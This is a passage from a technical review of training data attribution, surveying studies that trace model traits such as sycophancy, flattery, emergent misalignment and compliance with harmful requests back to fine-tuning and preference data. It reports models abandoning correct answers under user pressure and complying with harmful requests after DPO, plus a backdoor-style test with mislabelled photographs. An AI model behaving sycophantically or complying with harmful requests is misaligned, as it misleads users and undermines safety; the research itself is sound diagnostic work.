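Default damping values also vary. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) uses 10⁻⁸ as the default for a method related to EK-FAC, and notes that TRAK's developers recommend no damping because the random compression already has a similar effect. The same λ can also have different effects, because some software adds it to the Hessian of the average loss and some adds it to the Hessian of the total loss. With 100,000 examples, adding 10⁻⁸ to the first is equivalent to adding 0.001 to the second.

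*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids the Hessian by estimating influence from many parameter settings close to the trained model. The analyst still has to choose how close, and the paper shows that this choice plays the role of λ.

### Adding up the scores of a group

Researchers usually estimate the influence of a whole source by adding up the scores of its examples. Koh, Ang and colleagues tested this in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) on five datasets, using logistic regression, a simple classifier that takes little compute to retrain. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data, mostly from examples that resembled one another, to make the task hard.

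The sums ranked the groups well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 between predicted and actual effects. They usually underestimated the effects, as in the example of the 100 values, but not for groups whose removal improved the prediction being tested. The method also worked for a natural kind of source, the individual workers who had written sentences for a language dataset, with rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.86 across genres of text. The number of examples a worker had contributed did not predict that worker's influence.

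The high correlations surprised Koh and colleagues, because their theory gave no general reason to expect them. They constructed artificial data on which the summed score had the opposite sign to a more accurate estimate, called a Newton step. They also found that underestimation is worst when few of the remaining examples resemble the removed ones, such as when all the zeros are removed. The Newton step uses the curvature of only the remaining data. It is exact when the loss is quadratic, so it gives 0.089 and 0.20 in the one-parameter example, but it needs a new matrix inverse for every group.

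Later work found the sums less reliable. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared them with the results of retraining on six pairs of datasets and models, with models ranging from logistic regression to a small image network. For groups of very similar examples, the sums correlated strongly with the retraining results on one pair, but the correlation was close to zero on the harder pairs.

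### Correcting for near-duplicates

Heo and colleagues trace the problem to double counting. If two near-duplicates each look very helpful, their summed score promises twice the benefit, although adding both helps little more than adding one. Their correction takes account of how the behaviour itself curves as the parameters move:

corrected change = summed scores + ½ × (movement) · (curvature of behaviour) · (movement)

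Here, "movement" is the predicted change in the parameters from removing the whole group. Multiplying it by itself produces a term for every pair of examples, which is large when both examples move the model in directions that affect the behaviour similarly.

The corrected scores matched the results of retraining better than the plain sums did on all six pairs, raising the rank correlation by up to 0.67. An earlier correction, which instead refined the estimate of how the parameters moved, was unstable.

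The researchers also used the scores to choose 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples for fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B. Across seven tasks, the model averaged 57.3 when they picked the highest individual scores, 63.0 when they picked at random, and 66.9 when they applied the correction. These results suggest that double counting is a serious problem in instruction data. They don't show that the corrected scores predict the effect of removing a source from a language model, since the comparisons with retraining used only small models.

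The correction changes nothing in the one-parameter example, because the behaviour is θ itself and has no curvature. For an example where it can matter, suppose the flattery rate is 40% × [1 − (1 − 5θ)²]. The rate is 0% when θ is zero and levels off at 40% when θ reaches its trained value of 0.20. Small changes in θ from that value therefore have almost no effect, as one would expect when two sources overlap.

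| Source removed | Summed scores | With interaction term | True fall in flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 points | 6.4 points | 7.9 points |
| A and B | 0 points | 25.6 points | 40 points |

The plain scores identify neither source. The interaction term captures most of the effect and correctly predicts that removing both sources has far more than twice the effect of removing one. The remaining error comes from the predicted movement, which for A is still 0.08 instead of 0.089.

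*Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) addresses that part of the error by adjusting the predicted movement for the curvature lost when the group is removed. In the one-parameter example, this gives the correct values, 0.089 and 0.20. Using both corrections would make every figure in the flattery table exact, but only because the example is so simple.

Choi and colleagues also warn that opposing influences within a group can cancel in its total. In the one-parameter example, the ones and the zeros have summed scores of −0.16 and +0.16, so the dataset as a whole appears to have no influence. A fine-tuning dataset that contains both fawning and blunt answers could appear harmless for the same reason. To address this, Choi and colleagues divide a group into clusters of examples with similar effects before estimating its total. Their method was more accurate than plain summing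 on three small classifiers, but they measured accuracy against the tethered model that damped scores approximate, not against full retraining.

### Scoring a group by lost information

*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) instead scores a group of training examples by how much more uncertain one of the model's answers becomes without the group. To measure this, it replaces the network with a simpler statistical model, built from the network's gradients, that attaches a margin of uncertainty to every prediction.

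Searching for the best group directly would take too long, so the method picks examples one at a time. After each pick, it subtracts what that example explains. A near-duplicate of an earlier pick then scores close to zero, which prevents double counting.

In one test, the researchers added a small pattern to 1% of the training photographs and gave those photographs wrong labels. They looked for the altered photographs behind each resulting error. The method's top 50 results contained essentially all of the relevant photographs, while EK-FAC found 6% and TRAK 1%. However, simply comparing the network's internal representations of the images found 98.5%, so the test may mainly measure how well a method recognises the pattern.

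The method has a serious drawback for tracing dispositions, because its scores have no sign and don't depend on the training labels. In the one-parameter example, removing ten ones increases the uncertainty about θ by the same amount as removing ten zeros, though removing the ones lowers θ and removing the zeros raises it. Essays that praise flattery and essays that condemn it could both score highly, and an investigator would need another method to find out whether each essay made the model more or less likely to flatter.

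### Sources that push the same way

Correcting for double counting gives a better estimate of the combined effect of A and B, but it doesn't show which of them is responsible. Both corrections and the information score use the examples' gradients but not their sources. If the examples from A and B have the same gradients, swapping their source labels changes nothing, so the two sources get equal scores. In the flattery example, the interaction term gives each source 6.4 points.

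Equal scores are correct when the sources are interchangeable, as they are there. Fiction about rogue AI and essays warning about it are unlikely to have exactly the same gradients. Their gradients may share one large component and differ in many small ones, and both damping and random compression can hide those differences. Near-equal scores in a large model could therefore mean that the sources have the same effect, or that the method has discarded whatever distinguished them.

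An investigator can test this by repeating the calculation with less damping and less gradient compression. If the scores stay close together, the sources are probably interchangeable for the behaviour being measured. If the scores separate, as A and B did in the damping example, the difference depends on directions that the data barely determine, and the investigator needs a training run that includes one source without the other to choose between the answers.

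## Finding the training examples behind broad traits

A trait such as flattery or general harmfulness appears in thousands of different answers, so an investigator has to turn it into a single quantity before any method can trace it. The method then finds the training data that affect this quantity, but the quantity may not match the trait exactly.

### Turning a trait into a target

The most direct target is a set of judged answers. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, a study from the research group EleutherAI, a model answered each of 44 questions ten times, and another language model scored every answer for alignment with human values. The researchers subtracted each question's average score from the scores of its answers, so that better and worse answers to the same question counted in opposite directions. The target was the log-probability of the answers, weighted by these adjusted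 scores. Features shared by all ten answers to a question, such as being in English, mostly cancel out.

The target can also be inside the model. For every token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers average the activations over answers that show the trait and over answers that don't, then subtract the second average from the first. The difference is a direction, and researchers can score any text by how far its activations lie along it. They often call this direction a probe, or a persona vector if it represents a character trait. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that finds directions, called features, without labelled answers. It learns to rebuild the activations from a few features at a time, out of many thousands. People or language models then label each feature by reading the text that activates it most.

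*Concept Influence* replaces the model's output in the influence formula with such a direction. A training example scores highly if training on it would push the activations along the direction. A shortcut called the vector filter skips the gradients and measures only how far the example's own activations lie along the direction, not how training on the example would change the model. On 1,000 examples, the shortcut took 57 seconds and the full calculation about 20 minutes.

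### Which bad advice does the damage

Fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful data, such as wrong medical advice, can make it behave harmfully in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. EleutherAI studied whether all the harmful examples contribute equally. In the main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned the SFT version of Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice. The judge rated more than 95% of the model's answers as aligned before this fine-tuning and about 45% as misaligned afterwards, including answers about what it would do as ruler of the world and how to put out burning oil.

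The researchers ranked the examples with EK-FAC, removed a fifth of them and retrained. They trained 12 models for each filter, combining four random initialisations with three data orders. For comparison, they ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful prompts and answers.

| Fifth of the examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | almost unchanged |
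| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | nearly 55% |
| Most harmful, according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful, according to WildGuard | about 47% |

Retraining therefore confirmed the ranking. The random removals show that the smaller dataset doesn't explain the result, and repeating examples to keep the number of training steps constant made almost no difference. The researchers also trained separate models on each tenth of the ranked examples. The most influential tenth produced about 20 points more misalignment than a random tenth, and the least influential about 20 points less. Across the tenths in between, misalignment mostly decreased as influence decreased.

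Still, a model trained without the most influential fifth of the data was misaligned 40% of the time. The remaining 4,720 examples were all bad advice too, and training on a random 5% of the dataset was enough to produce roughly the same rate of misalignment as training on all of it. Because the data was so redundant, removing a fifth of it might not help much even if the examples were ranked perfectly.

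The researchers also tried an equal mix of good and bad advice. WildGuard rated a random bad example as more harmful than a random good one 99.98% of the time, while the influence scores ranked the bad example higher only 91.71% of the time. Yet removing the top fifth of examples by influence left slightly less misalignment than removing WildGuard's top fifth, so recognising bad advice is evidently a different task from finding the bad advice that causes broader misalignment.

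### One ranking, several explanations

In one of the most influential examples, an engineer interested in running software systems is told to concentrate on web-page design languages. In another, a customer service worker is told to explain a career break by claiming to have been an undercover intelligence agent. The least influential examples are milder. In one, an engineer with 14 years of experience asks for advanced courses and gets a recommendation for a free introductory one.

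To find out what the influential examples share, the researchers had a language model rate the advice on five properties, including how wrong and how confident it was. Influential examples tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but both correlations were only moderate. Choosing training data by these ratings also changed misalignment less than choosing it by influence. An example's length and the model's loss on it were weak predictors of its influence. The researchers ended the study without a convincing hypothesis about what makes an example influential.

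The influential examples may also be easier to learn from. A model trained on only the least influential fifth gave wrong career advice just under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for the full dataset. Broad misalignment therefore has at least three possible explanations: how wrong the advice is, how assertively it is worded, and how quickly the model learns to give bad advice of any kind.

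This is an identifiability problem, because the three properties tend to vary together. Advice that is the plain opposite of the truth is usually blunt, and it may be easier to imitate than subtly unhelpful advice. Removing the top fifth removes much of all three, so misalignment should fall under any of the three explanations.

Rewriting each answer in four versions and training a separate model on each version could separate wrongness from assertiveness, as with the newspaper's advice column. To control for ease of learning, the models would need to train until they all gave bad career advice equally often. A difference in broad misalignment would count against the third explanation only if the models were matched in this way.

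Influence scores also differ between models. Between most pairs of models, the rank correlation of the scores was 0.3 to 0.6 for wrong advice about cars, and it was sometimes negative for career and educational advice. Different seeds of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. When the researchers filtered Olmo 3's data using another model's scores, the effect was generally smaller than when they used Olmo 3's own. The advice is equally wrong whichever model trains on it, so wrongness alone can't explain why the scores differ. Models could differ in how easily they learn the examples, but they could also differ in how sensitive they are to wrongness or tone.

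### Influence on a direction

*Concept Influence* tested its method on four datasets, each half benign and half harmful or mistaken. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining lowered the trait score in every setting. Training on only the top-scoring 10% to 20% of examples could make a model much more "evil" than training on the full dataset. Using a direction as the target worked better than using individual answers for both traits in all four domains.

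One reason may be that a single answer contains a lot besides the trait. In one test, the model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. The researchers grouped the training data by SAE feature and looked for the most influential groups. Ordinary influence functions pointed to features labelled as legal terms and tax relief, while the direction pointed to features labelled as oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

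The vector filter did well when the training data resembled the trait, but sometimes failed completely on the dataset of maths mistakes. It did best on OpenAssistant, a collection of real conversations in which about 2% to 3% of the content is toxic. A model trained on only the 5% of the data that the filter ranked safest followed instructions as well as one trained on all the data, and its "evil" score was 0.8 out of 100 instead of 2.3.

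The retraining tests support using these rankings as filters, but they don't identify one correct ranking. On three of the four synthetic datasets, scores from the two gradient-based methods correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45, yet removing the top examples from either ranking reduced the trait. The benign and harmful halves shared a domain, which kept the topic roughly constant, but the experiments didn't separate harmfulness from tone or difficulty.

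### Preference pairs that reward compliance

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) traced a fault that nobody had deliberately introduced. After DPO, OLMo 2 7B sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a word limit. It did so in 7.6% of answers to 120 such prompts, compared with almost none before DPO.

To build the probe, the researchers took harmful and harmless answers to 150 prompts, ran them through the SFT model and subtracted the activations of the harmless answers from those of the harmful ones. For each of the 378,341 preference pairs in the DPO data, they subtracted the activations of the rejected answer from those of the preferred one. They ranked the pairs by how closely the direction of this difference matched that of the probe. They then removed the top pairs, or swapped their preferred and rejected answers,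 and repeated DPO. The table shows how often the new models complied.

| Ranking method | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| Gradients | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% | 2.5% |
| Language model judging toxicity | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Probe | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

The probe was the best method for 30,000 pairs, but gradients and the toxicity judge were better for 3,000. The pairs it ranked highest consistently had a harmful request, a preferred answer that complied and a rejected answer that refused, so here the ranking led to an explanation as well as a filter.

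Switching the labels is also a good control for rival properties, because the text stays the same and only the preference changes. But switching 30,000 random pairs lowered the rate to 5.0%, so not all of the probe's 78% reduction came from finding the right pairs. The margins of error account for differences between prompts but not between training runs. Since random removals alone gave rates from 6.7% to 8.2%, small differences between the methods may be noise.

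Twenty language models had written the answers. Removing all data from the four models most over-represented among the probe's top pairs cut the rate to 2.3%. This doesn't show which property of their answers was responsible, since a model's answers share a style as well as a willingness to comply.

### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of probe to trace sycophancy in Olmo 3 7B, but the probe failed. The researchers asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly, then challenged each answer in eleven ways. The model abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO. Removing the 60,000 preference pairs that the probe ranked highest, out of about 260,000, didn't reduce the rate after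 DPO.

That failure alone doesn't prove that the cause is diffuse. A random 75,000 pairs were enough to produce the full rate, and 200,000 remained after the removal. The top pairs could therefore have had more effect than the others even though removing them made no difference. The probe could also have ranked the wrong pairs.

Training on a small selection avoids the first problem. Blank and colleagues selected 25,000 pairs, too few to produce the full rate of sycophancy. They chose them by estimating how much an instruction to be sycophantic would favour the preferred answer over the rejected one. These pairs produced less than 3 points more sycophancy than 25,000 random ones, and no more under Olmo 3's own training settings. The same selection method did work on an older preference dataset. Together, the two tests make it likely that the cause is spread across many pairs, although an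 untried method might still find a small group responsible.

There is little in the text of the pairs to filter out. Only 11 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model giving up a correct answer. A language model classified 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of rejected ones as agreeing with the user's position. When just one of the two answers endorsed a false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time.

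The cause appears to be which models wrote the answers. In nearly half the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic in the same test. Training on this part of the data alone gave a sycophancy rate of 35%. Training on the same text with the labels reversed gave 0.6%, well below the rate before DPO.

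Blank and colleagues then trained 15 models on the same prompts, with answers from different pairs of models. The logarithm of the ratio between the paired models' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy rates. SFT on the preferred answers alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, so the contrast between the answers matters.

This is well-controlled evidence that the pairing of models caused the change, but weaker evidence that their sycophancy was what mattered. Each pair came from a single model family, so the two models differed mainly in size, and larger models were often more sycophantic. The trained model might have learned some other habit that comes with size. Pairing two models of similar size and quality but different sycophancy would help separate these explanations.

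*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) graded answers in three datasets of human preferences and found that the answers people preferred were slightly more validating on average. The preference for agreement varied with the subject and with whether the user was right, and it was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. The grades don't establish what a model would learn from these data.

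### A dispute about the stage

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that sycophancy is largely in place before preference optimisation. They tested the same Olmo 3 checkpoints with maths and medical questions and found that the model abandoned correct answers 60.5% of the time after SFT and 63.8% after DPO. They challenged its answers in four increasingly forceful ways, ending with a citation. A model that already gives in to most of these challenges has less room to get worse, which may partly explain the disagreement with Blank and colleagues.

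Yang and colleagues also scored the training data against a sycophancy direction. In Olmo 3, preference data scored slightly higher on average than SFT data, but the model was trained on about 17 times as many SFT examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets were all from SFT. They infer that SFT gives the model the most exposure to sycophancy. They didn't retrain the model without the high-scoring data, and they say the scores are not definitive evidence of causation. If an example's influence depends on the training method, as Blank and colleagues found, exposure is also a poor measure of effect.

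A high score on the direction could partly reflect a cheerful tone. The highest-scoring datasets often contained personas and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun". *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) rated answers at seven levels of sycophancy and found that flattery, over-eagerness and positive sentiment rose steeply together, while agreement with the user's beliefs rose much less.

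Yang and colleagues reduced this risk by deriving the direction from pairs of answers that differed only in one letter, which marked the choice that agreed or disagreed with the user. They added the direction to the models' activations to check whether it increased sycophancy, and it clearly did in two of the three models. In the third, Olmo 3, adding it raised the judged sycophancy score by only 0.8 points out of 100, with a standard error of 3.4, though subtracting it lowered the score by 11 points.

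### Attribution to learned features

Attribution can also target a simplified model of the behaviour. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) used ridge regression on the activity of 75 SAE features to predict how strongly Llama 3.2 3B would tend to refuse a prompt. They then estimated how one training step on each of 200 examples would change the regression's coefficients. Some examples mainly affected features unrelated to the examples' purpose, and retraining without them improved accuracy by up to 4.5 points.

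That result supports the choice of examples to remove, but the explanation is less certain. On a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, the regression predicted refusals correctly 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome. Its advantage over that baseline was larger on a balanced set of harmful prompts, at 63.9% against 50%. If several features are correlated, the ridge penalty also affects how much weight each one gets.

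In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to trace features back to pretraining. They fine-tuned four models on good or bad advice in the same field and compared the features, so that changes due to the field would cancel out. In Gemma 3 27B, amplifying a feature associated with a harmful persona made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Randomly chosen features almost never had such an effect in the other three models. The features therefore influence misalignment, but these results don't show where they came from.

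To look for the origin of these features, the researchers ranked one million web documents by how strongly each one activated them. The top documents included sarcastic opinion pieces, stories about villains and accounts of domination. The documents came from Olmo 3's corpus because the models' own pretraining data is not public.

Fine-tuning on the top documents produced little coherent misalignment. For Gemma 3, the highest rate was 4.6%, and 32% of the answers were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents, fine-tuning on those examples produced a rate of up to 10.4%, with under 10% of answers incoherent. The same procedure with random documents gave 4.0%. The writing process was the same in both cases, so the difference is good evidence that the content of the documents matters. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the question-and-answer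 format from that of GPT-4o-mini's phrasing, since the new examples had both.

These experiments show how the documents can affect a finished model, but not whether similar documents created the features during pretraining. Vetter and colleagues call their attribution correlational. Testing for causation directly would require adding or removing such documents during earlier training, which they didn't have the resources to do.

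Removing only the top documents might not be enough, either. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found persona vectors in Olmo 3 after 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. If such a small part of the corpus can form them, the text responsible is probably common, and a useful test would have to remove whole kinds of writing.

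## Attribution without the developer's data

Retraining and gradient methods need the training data, and most people who ask where a model's disposition came from don't have it. A journalist or a regulator may only be able to chat with the model. Some developers release a model's weights (its parameters), fewer release checkpoints saved during training, and very few release the training data.

Missing data is harder to work around than a missing model. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) considers outsiders who have the training data but can't inspect the model. They can train a proxy model on the same data and calculate influence scores from it. This worked well when the proxy had the same general architecture as the hidden model, even if it differed in size. It failed when the architectures didn't match, even when the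 researchers trained the proxy to imitate the hidden model's outputs. These scenarios all assume full access to the data, because without it there are no examples to score. Outsiders who lack the data have to use less direct evidence.

### Comparing checkpoints

Checkpoints show when a behaviour appeared. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* tested 741 checkpoints from 30 open model lineages, and followed 29 of those lineages from base model to release. Each test began with a short first-person account, such as one from someone who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers wrote the model's first verdict so that every checkpoint started from the same answer. The user then stated the opposite opinion, questioned the answer or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict.

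The neutral remark is needed as a control because models also change their verdicts without pressure. At the end of Olmo 3 7B's first pretraining stage, the average probability of a switch after the neutral remark was 46%. The study therefore counts only the extra switching that follows an opposing opinion.

This amount rose at different stages of training in different lineages. In Olmo 3 7B it rose from 24 to 59 percentage points in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when instruction data entered the mix. K2-Horizon 3.7B already showed the tendency at its first public checkpoint, while Apertus v1 8B showed little of it until SFT. Between base model and release, the amount rose in some lineages and fell in others, with a median change of 11 points. So in most of these models, post-training adjusted an existing tendency.

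The pattern of which accounts a model gives way on develops differently. The researchers measured the effect of pressure on each of 240 accounts, then tested how well a checkpoint's pattern predicted the released model's. They counted only the improvement over a prediction from the checkpoint's answers without pressure. For the typical base model, the pattern removed 3% of the remaining prediction error. The figure was 39% to 89% for SFT checkpoints of the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models, and generally 78% to 97% for DPO checkpoints. The exceptions include five Olmo 3 models that went straight from pretraining to RL, for which the base model's pattern already removed 33% to 94%.

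Models with the same base can therefore have different weak spots. Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B shares a base model with Hermes 3, another developer's version. On the peanut account, the opposing opinion raised Hermes 3's probability of switching from 12% to 94%, but raised the Meta model's only from 49% to 60%. An auditor who wants to know which accounts will make a released model switch should test its own earlier checkpoints if they are public. For Tülu 3 70B, 90% of the accounts that looked most sensitive at the DPO checkpoint were also among the most sensitive in the final model. The overlap was 50% when the accounts were picked using a model with the same base but different post-training, and would be 20% with random picking.

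### Why a stage is not yet a source

These results show when a change occurred, but the study acknowledges that data, training objective, duration and model size vary together, so it can't isolate a cause. Olmo 3's midtraining data combined instructions, worked reasoning and other selected text. Any of these could have caused the jump, or the model may simply have learned to follow a conversation. The second explanation fits the finding that the model's tendency to adopt an opinion stated within a single message hardly changed during the jump.

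The name of a stage also gives little information about what its data contained. Blank and colleagues reversed the effect of DPO on sycophancy just by swapping the labels on the same answers. The order of training matters too, since identical DPO on a different SFT checkpoint might have produced a different pattern.

Late checkpoints also have an advantage in any test of how well a checkpoint predicts the final model. If RL changes a model very little after DPO, the DPO checkpoint will predict the final model well, whatever originally produced the pattern. That result is useful evidence about timing, but it doesn't show what the model would have done without the DPO data.

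Many developers release only a base model and a finished one. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) compares such pairs in six families, because no finer comparison is available for all six. The difference between the two models includes every stage of post-training, so it amounts to the effect of a single very large source. Separating the stages takes controlled training paths like those in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*

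### Searching an open corpus

If the corpus is public, an outsider can search it for the words a model produced. OLMoTrace, a free tool from the Allen Institute for AI, does this for the institute's OLMo models in about 4.5 seconds per answer. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data and keeps the most unusual ones. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by relevance to the conversation. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) warn users not to interpret the documents as causes of the answer.

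Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, used the tool to study moral reasoning. They asked OLMo 2 32B to reason step by step about whether various actions were permissible, and traced 26,382 of its English answers. Of the retrieved documents, 96.4% came from pretraining data, but so did nearly all of the text that the tool could search, so the figure doesn't show that the model learned its morals there. The table compares their result with Liu and colleagues' breakdown of the training data.

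| Stage | Share of retrieved documents | Share of all documents | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 96.4% | 97.4% | 99.2% |
| Midtraining | 0.8% | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| Post-training | 2.8% | 0.05% | 0.03% |

Pretraining's share was slightly lower than picking documents at random would have produced. Post-training documents turned up about 50 times as often as expected from their number, or 80 times as often as expected from their token count. Midtraining's share was low for its number of documents but roughly in proportion to its number of tokens.

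The shared phrases also don't show that post-training mattered 50 times as much. Post-training data contains many step-by-step explanations like those the model was writing, so the two would share phrases wherever the model's moral views came from. Farid and colleagues raise this possibility to explain why the later stages supplied a much larger share for Russian answers. The limit of ten documents per phrase distorts the shares further, because a phrase found on a million web pages counts no more than one found on ten.

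The matches also cover only about 3.1% of the tokens in the model's English answers. They occur mostly in the intermediate reasoning and seldom in the final verdict, where a moral disposition would show. Farid and colleagues take the low overlap as a sign that the model generalises from varied text instead of copying it. They are probably right, but a verbatim search would also find low overlap if the model had closely paraphrased a few sources.

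Small changes in wording can defeat such a search. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on fragments of seven tokens, which seldom contain a renamed variable. On fragments longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranks, because each renamed variable breaks the match.

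Even a complete count of what follows a phrase in the training corpus doesn't reliably predict how a model will continue that phrase. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) compared the predictions of Pythia models with the tokens that follow the same words in their training data. The two agreed almost perfectly for 20% of the sampled passages, and agreement on the rest ranged from fair to almost none. The sample deliberately mixed rare and common passages of different lengths, so the 20% figure doesn't apply to ordinary text. The models did surprisingly badly on common passages with many plausible continuations. Prompts that test for flattery are usually open-ended in this way, so counts of flattering and frank replies in the corpus may be a poor guide to which kind the model will give.

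### Political text and political leanings

Researchers can also classify a corpus by the opinions it contains, without matching words. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues did this in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) for Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, which they chose to minimise overlap between the pretraining corpora. Every dataset contained between 1.7 and 6.3 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. The researchers then measured how far the documents in each dataset supported or opposed eight policies, such as a larger welfare state, and compared the results with the models' responses to 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. The average correlation between a model's stances and those in its training data was 0.88.

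A high correlation between a model's politics and a pretraining corpus can't show which corpus was responsible, because the corpora had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. Olmo 3's base model had a correlation of 0.92 with its main pretraining corpus. If a second corpus has a correlation of 0.96 with the first, the model's correlation with the second must lie between 0.77 and 0.99, even if the model never saw it. The figure of 0.92 is also uncertain, with an interval from 0.62 to 0.99, because it is based on only eight policies.

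The same problem arises between training stages. The base model's stances can't have come from SFT, which happened later, so Ceron and colleagues have good reason to think the leaning begins in pretraining. But the SFT data leans the same way, and more strongly on five of the eight policies, so the finished model might have kept its stances from pretraining, or SFT might have produced them anyway.

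One policy area, law and order, distinguishes the sources a little. The DPO data had a clearer stance on it than almost all the other datasets, yet the Olmo 3 models had only a very weak stance at every stage, so DPO evidently did not transfer the data's stance to the models. This fits the finding in *Value Drifts* that popular preference datasets seldom contrast different stances. One policy area is weak evidence, but looking for issues on which the datasets disagree is a better strategy than adding more on which they agree. Ceron and colleagues describe their correlations as associative, not causal.

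### Comparing different developers' models

*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) catalogues the architecture and training data of 92 open base models released between 2019 and 2024. It uses regression to predict the models' benchmark scores from these details, then identifies which details matter most to the predictions. An outsider could try the same method to predict how often each model flatters users.

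Developers differ in several choices at once, which makes it hard to isolate one cause by comparing their models. Suppose one company's models flatter users in 30% of tests and another's in 10%. The first company uses more forum text, pays people to compare answers and released its models a year later. Any of these differences could explain the 20-point gap. Testing five more model sizes from each company wouldn't help, because every model from the first company would still have all three properties. Comparing sizes within one company removes the differences between companies, but those models usually share a corpus, so the comparison can't show its effect.

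The number of models in such a study can therefore be misleading. If 92 models came from 20 families and each family used one corpus, the regression would have only 20 different corpora. It could estimate a baseline and separate effects for at most 19 features of the data. Newer models also tend to be larger and to train on more tokens, which makes each estimate less certain even when the features are not perfectly collinear. Ranking the features by importance would then be unstable in the way that *The Attribution Impossibility* describes.

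Breaking up these bundles requires models trained for the purpose, but the outsider doesn't have to train them. *DataDecide* (2025) describes a public suite of 1,050 models that combines 25 data recipes with 14 model sizes and three random seeds. Every recipe appears at every size, so recipe and size are uncorrelated. Some recipes leave out a particular kind of text, so an outsider can measure a leave-one-out effect without training anything. The main limitation is that the models are small, with at most about a billion parameters, and have had no post-training. This makes the suite better suited to studying early signs of a disposition than the behavior of a finished assistant.

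### Recognising a dataset from a model's correlations

Sometimes an outsider suspects that the developer used a particular dataset and wants to check. Datasets contain accidental patterns that a model can pick up. For example, if the word "exam" appeared mostly in the fearful posts of an emotion dataset, a classifier trained on that dataset would link exams with fear. *idSCD* (Gobeajă, Hodoroagă et al., 2026) treats the full set of links between keywords and classes as a fingerprint of the dataset, and calculates the links by comparing the model's internal representation of each keyword with the weights for each class.

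Their controlled test used twelve datasets in three groups, covering emotions, the native languages of people writing in English, and the sections of medical abstracts. For each group, they trained one classifier on all the datasets and others with one dataset missing. The difference between the full classifier's fingerprint and each of the others gave the change due to the missing dataset. In all twelve cases, this change resembled the fingerprint of the missing dataset more than that of any other in its group. This is convincing evidence that datasets leave recognisable traces, but the test requires models trained with one dataset left out, which an outsider doesn't have.

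The practical version compares the model directly with a reference classifier trained only on the suspected dataset. It scored 0.98 on the emotion datasets, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It beat four existing methods on the emotion and medical groups and did slightly worse than the best of them on native languages. The medical result needs some caution because those datasets came from sorting one collection into distinct topics, which makes their fingerprints easier to tell apart.

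The experiment's results may also overstate what an outsider could achieve. The researchers extracted a separate keyword list for each training mixture and entered zeros for any keyword missing from the list. Those zeros could reveal which datasets were in the mixture, and someone without the training text couldn't produce the list.

An outsider would also need the model's weights, the suspected dataset and the checkpoint from which training started. The tests used classifiers with 14 million parameters, so it is unclear whether the method would work on a chatbot. Gobeajă and colleagues add that a very similar dataset could produce a high score even if the developer never used the suspected one. Even a correct match would show only that the dataset was present, not whether it caused a disposition.

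### What developers disclose

All of these approaches depend on what developers choose to publish. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the pretraining documentation of 41 model releases against 24 criteria. The 14 releases with substantial access to data and code met 16.1 criteria on average, while the 27 that offered weights but little else met 5.2. Of those 27, 23 gave the size of their training data. None of the 27 adequately described how much came from each domain, such as news or forums, and a regression across developers needs those figures.

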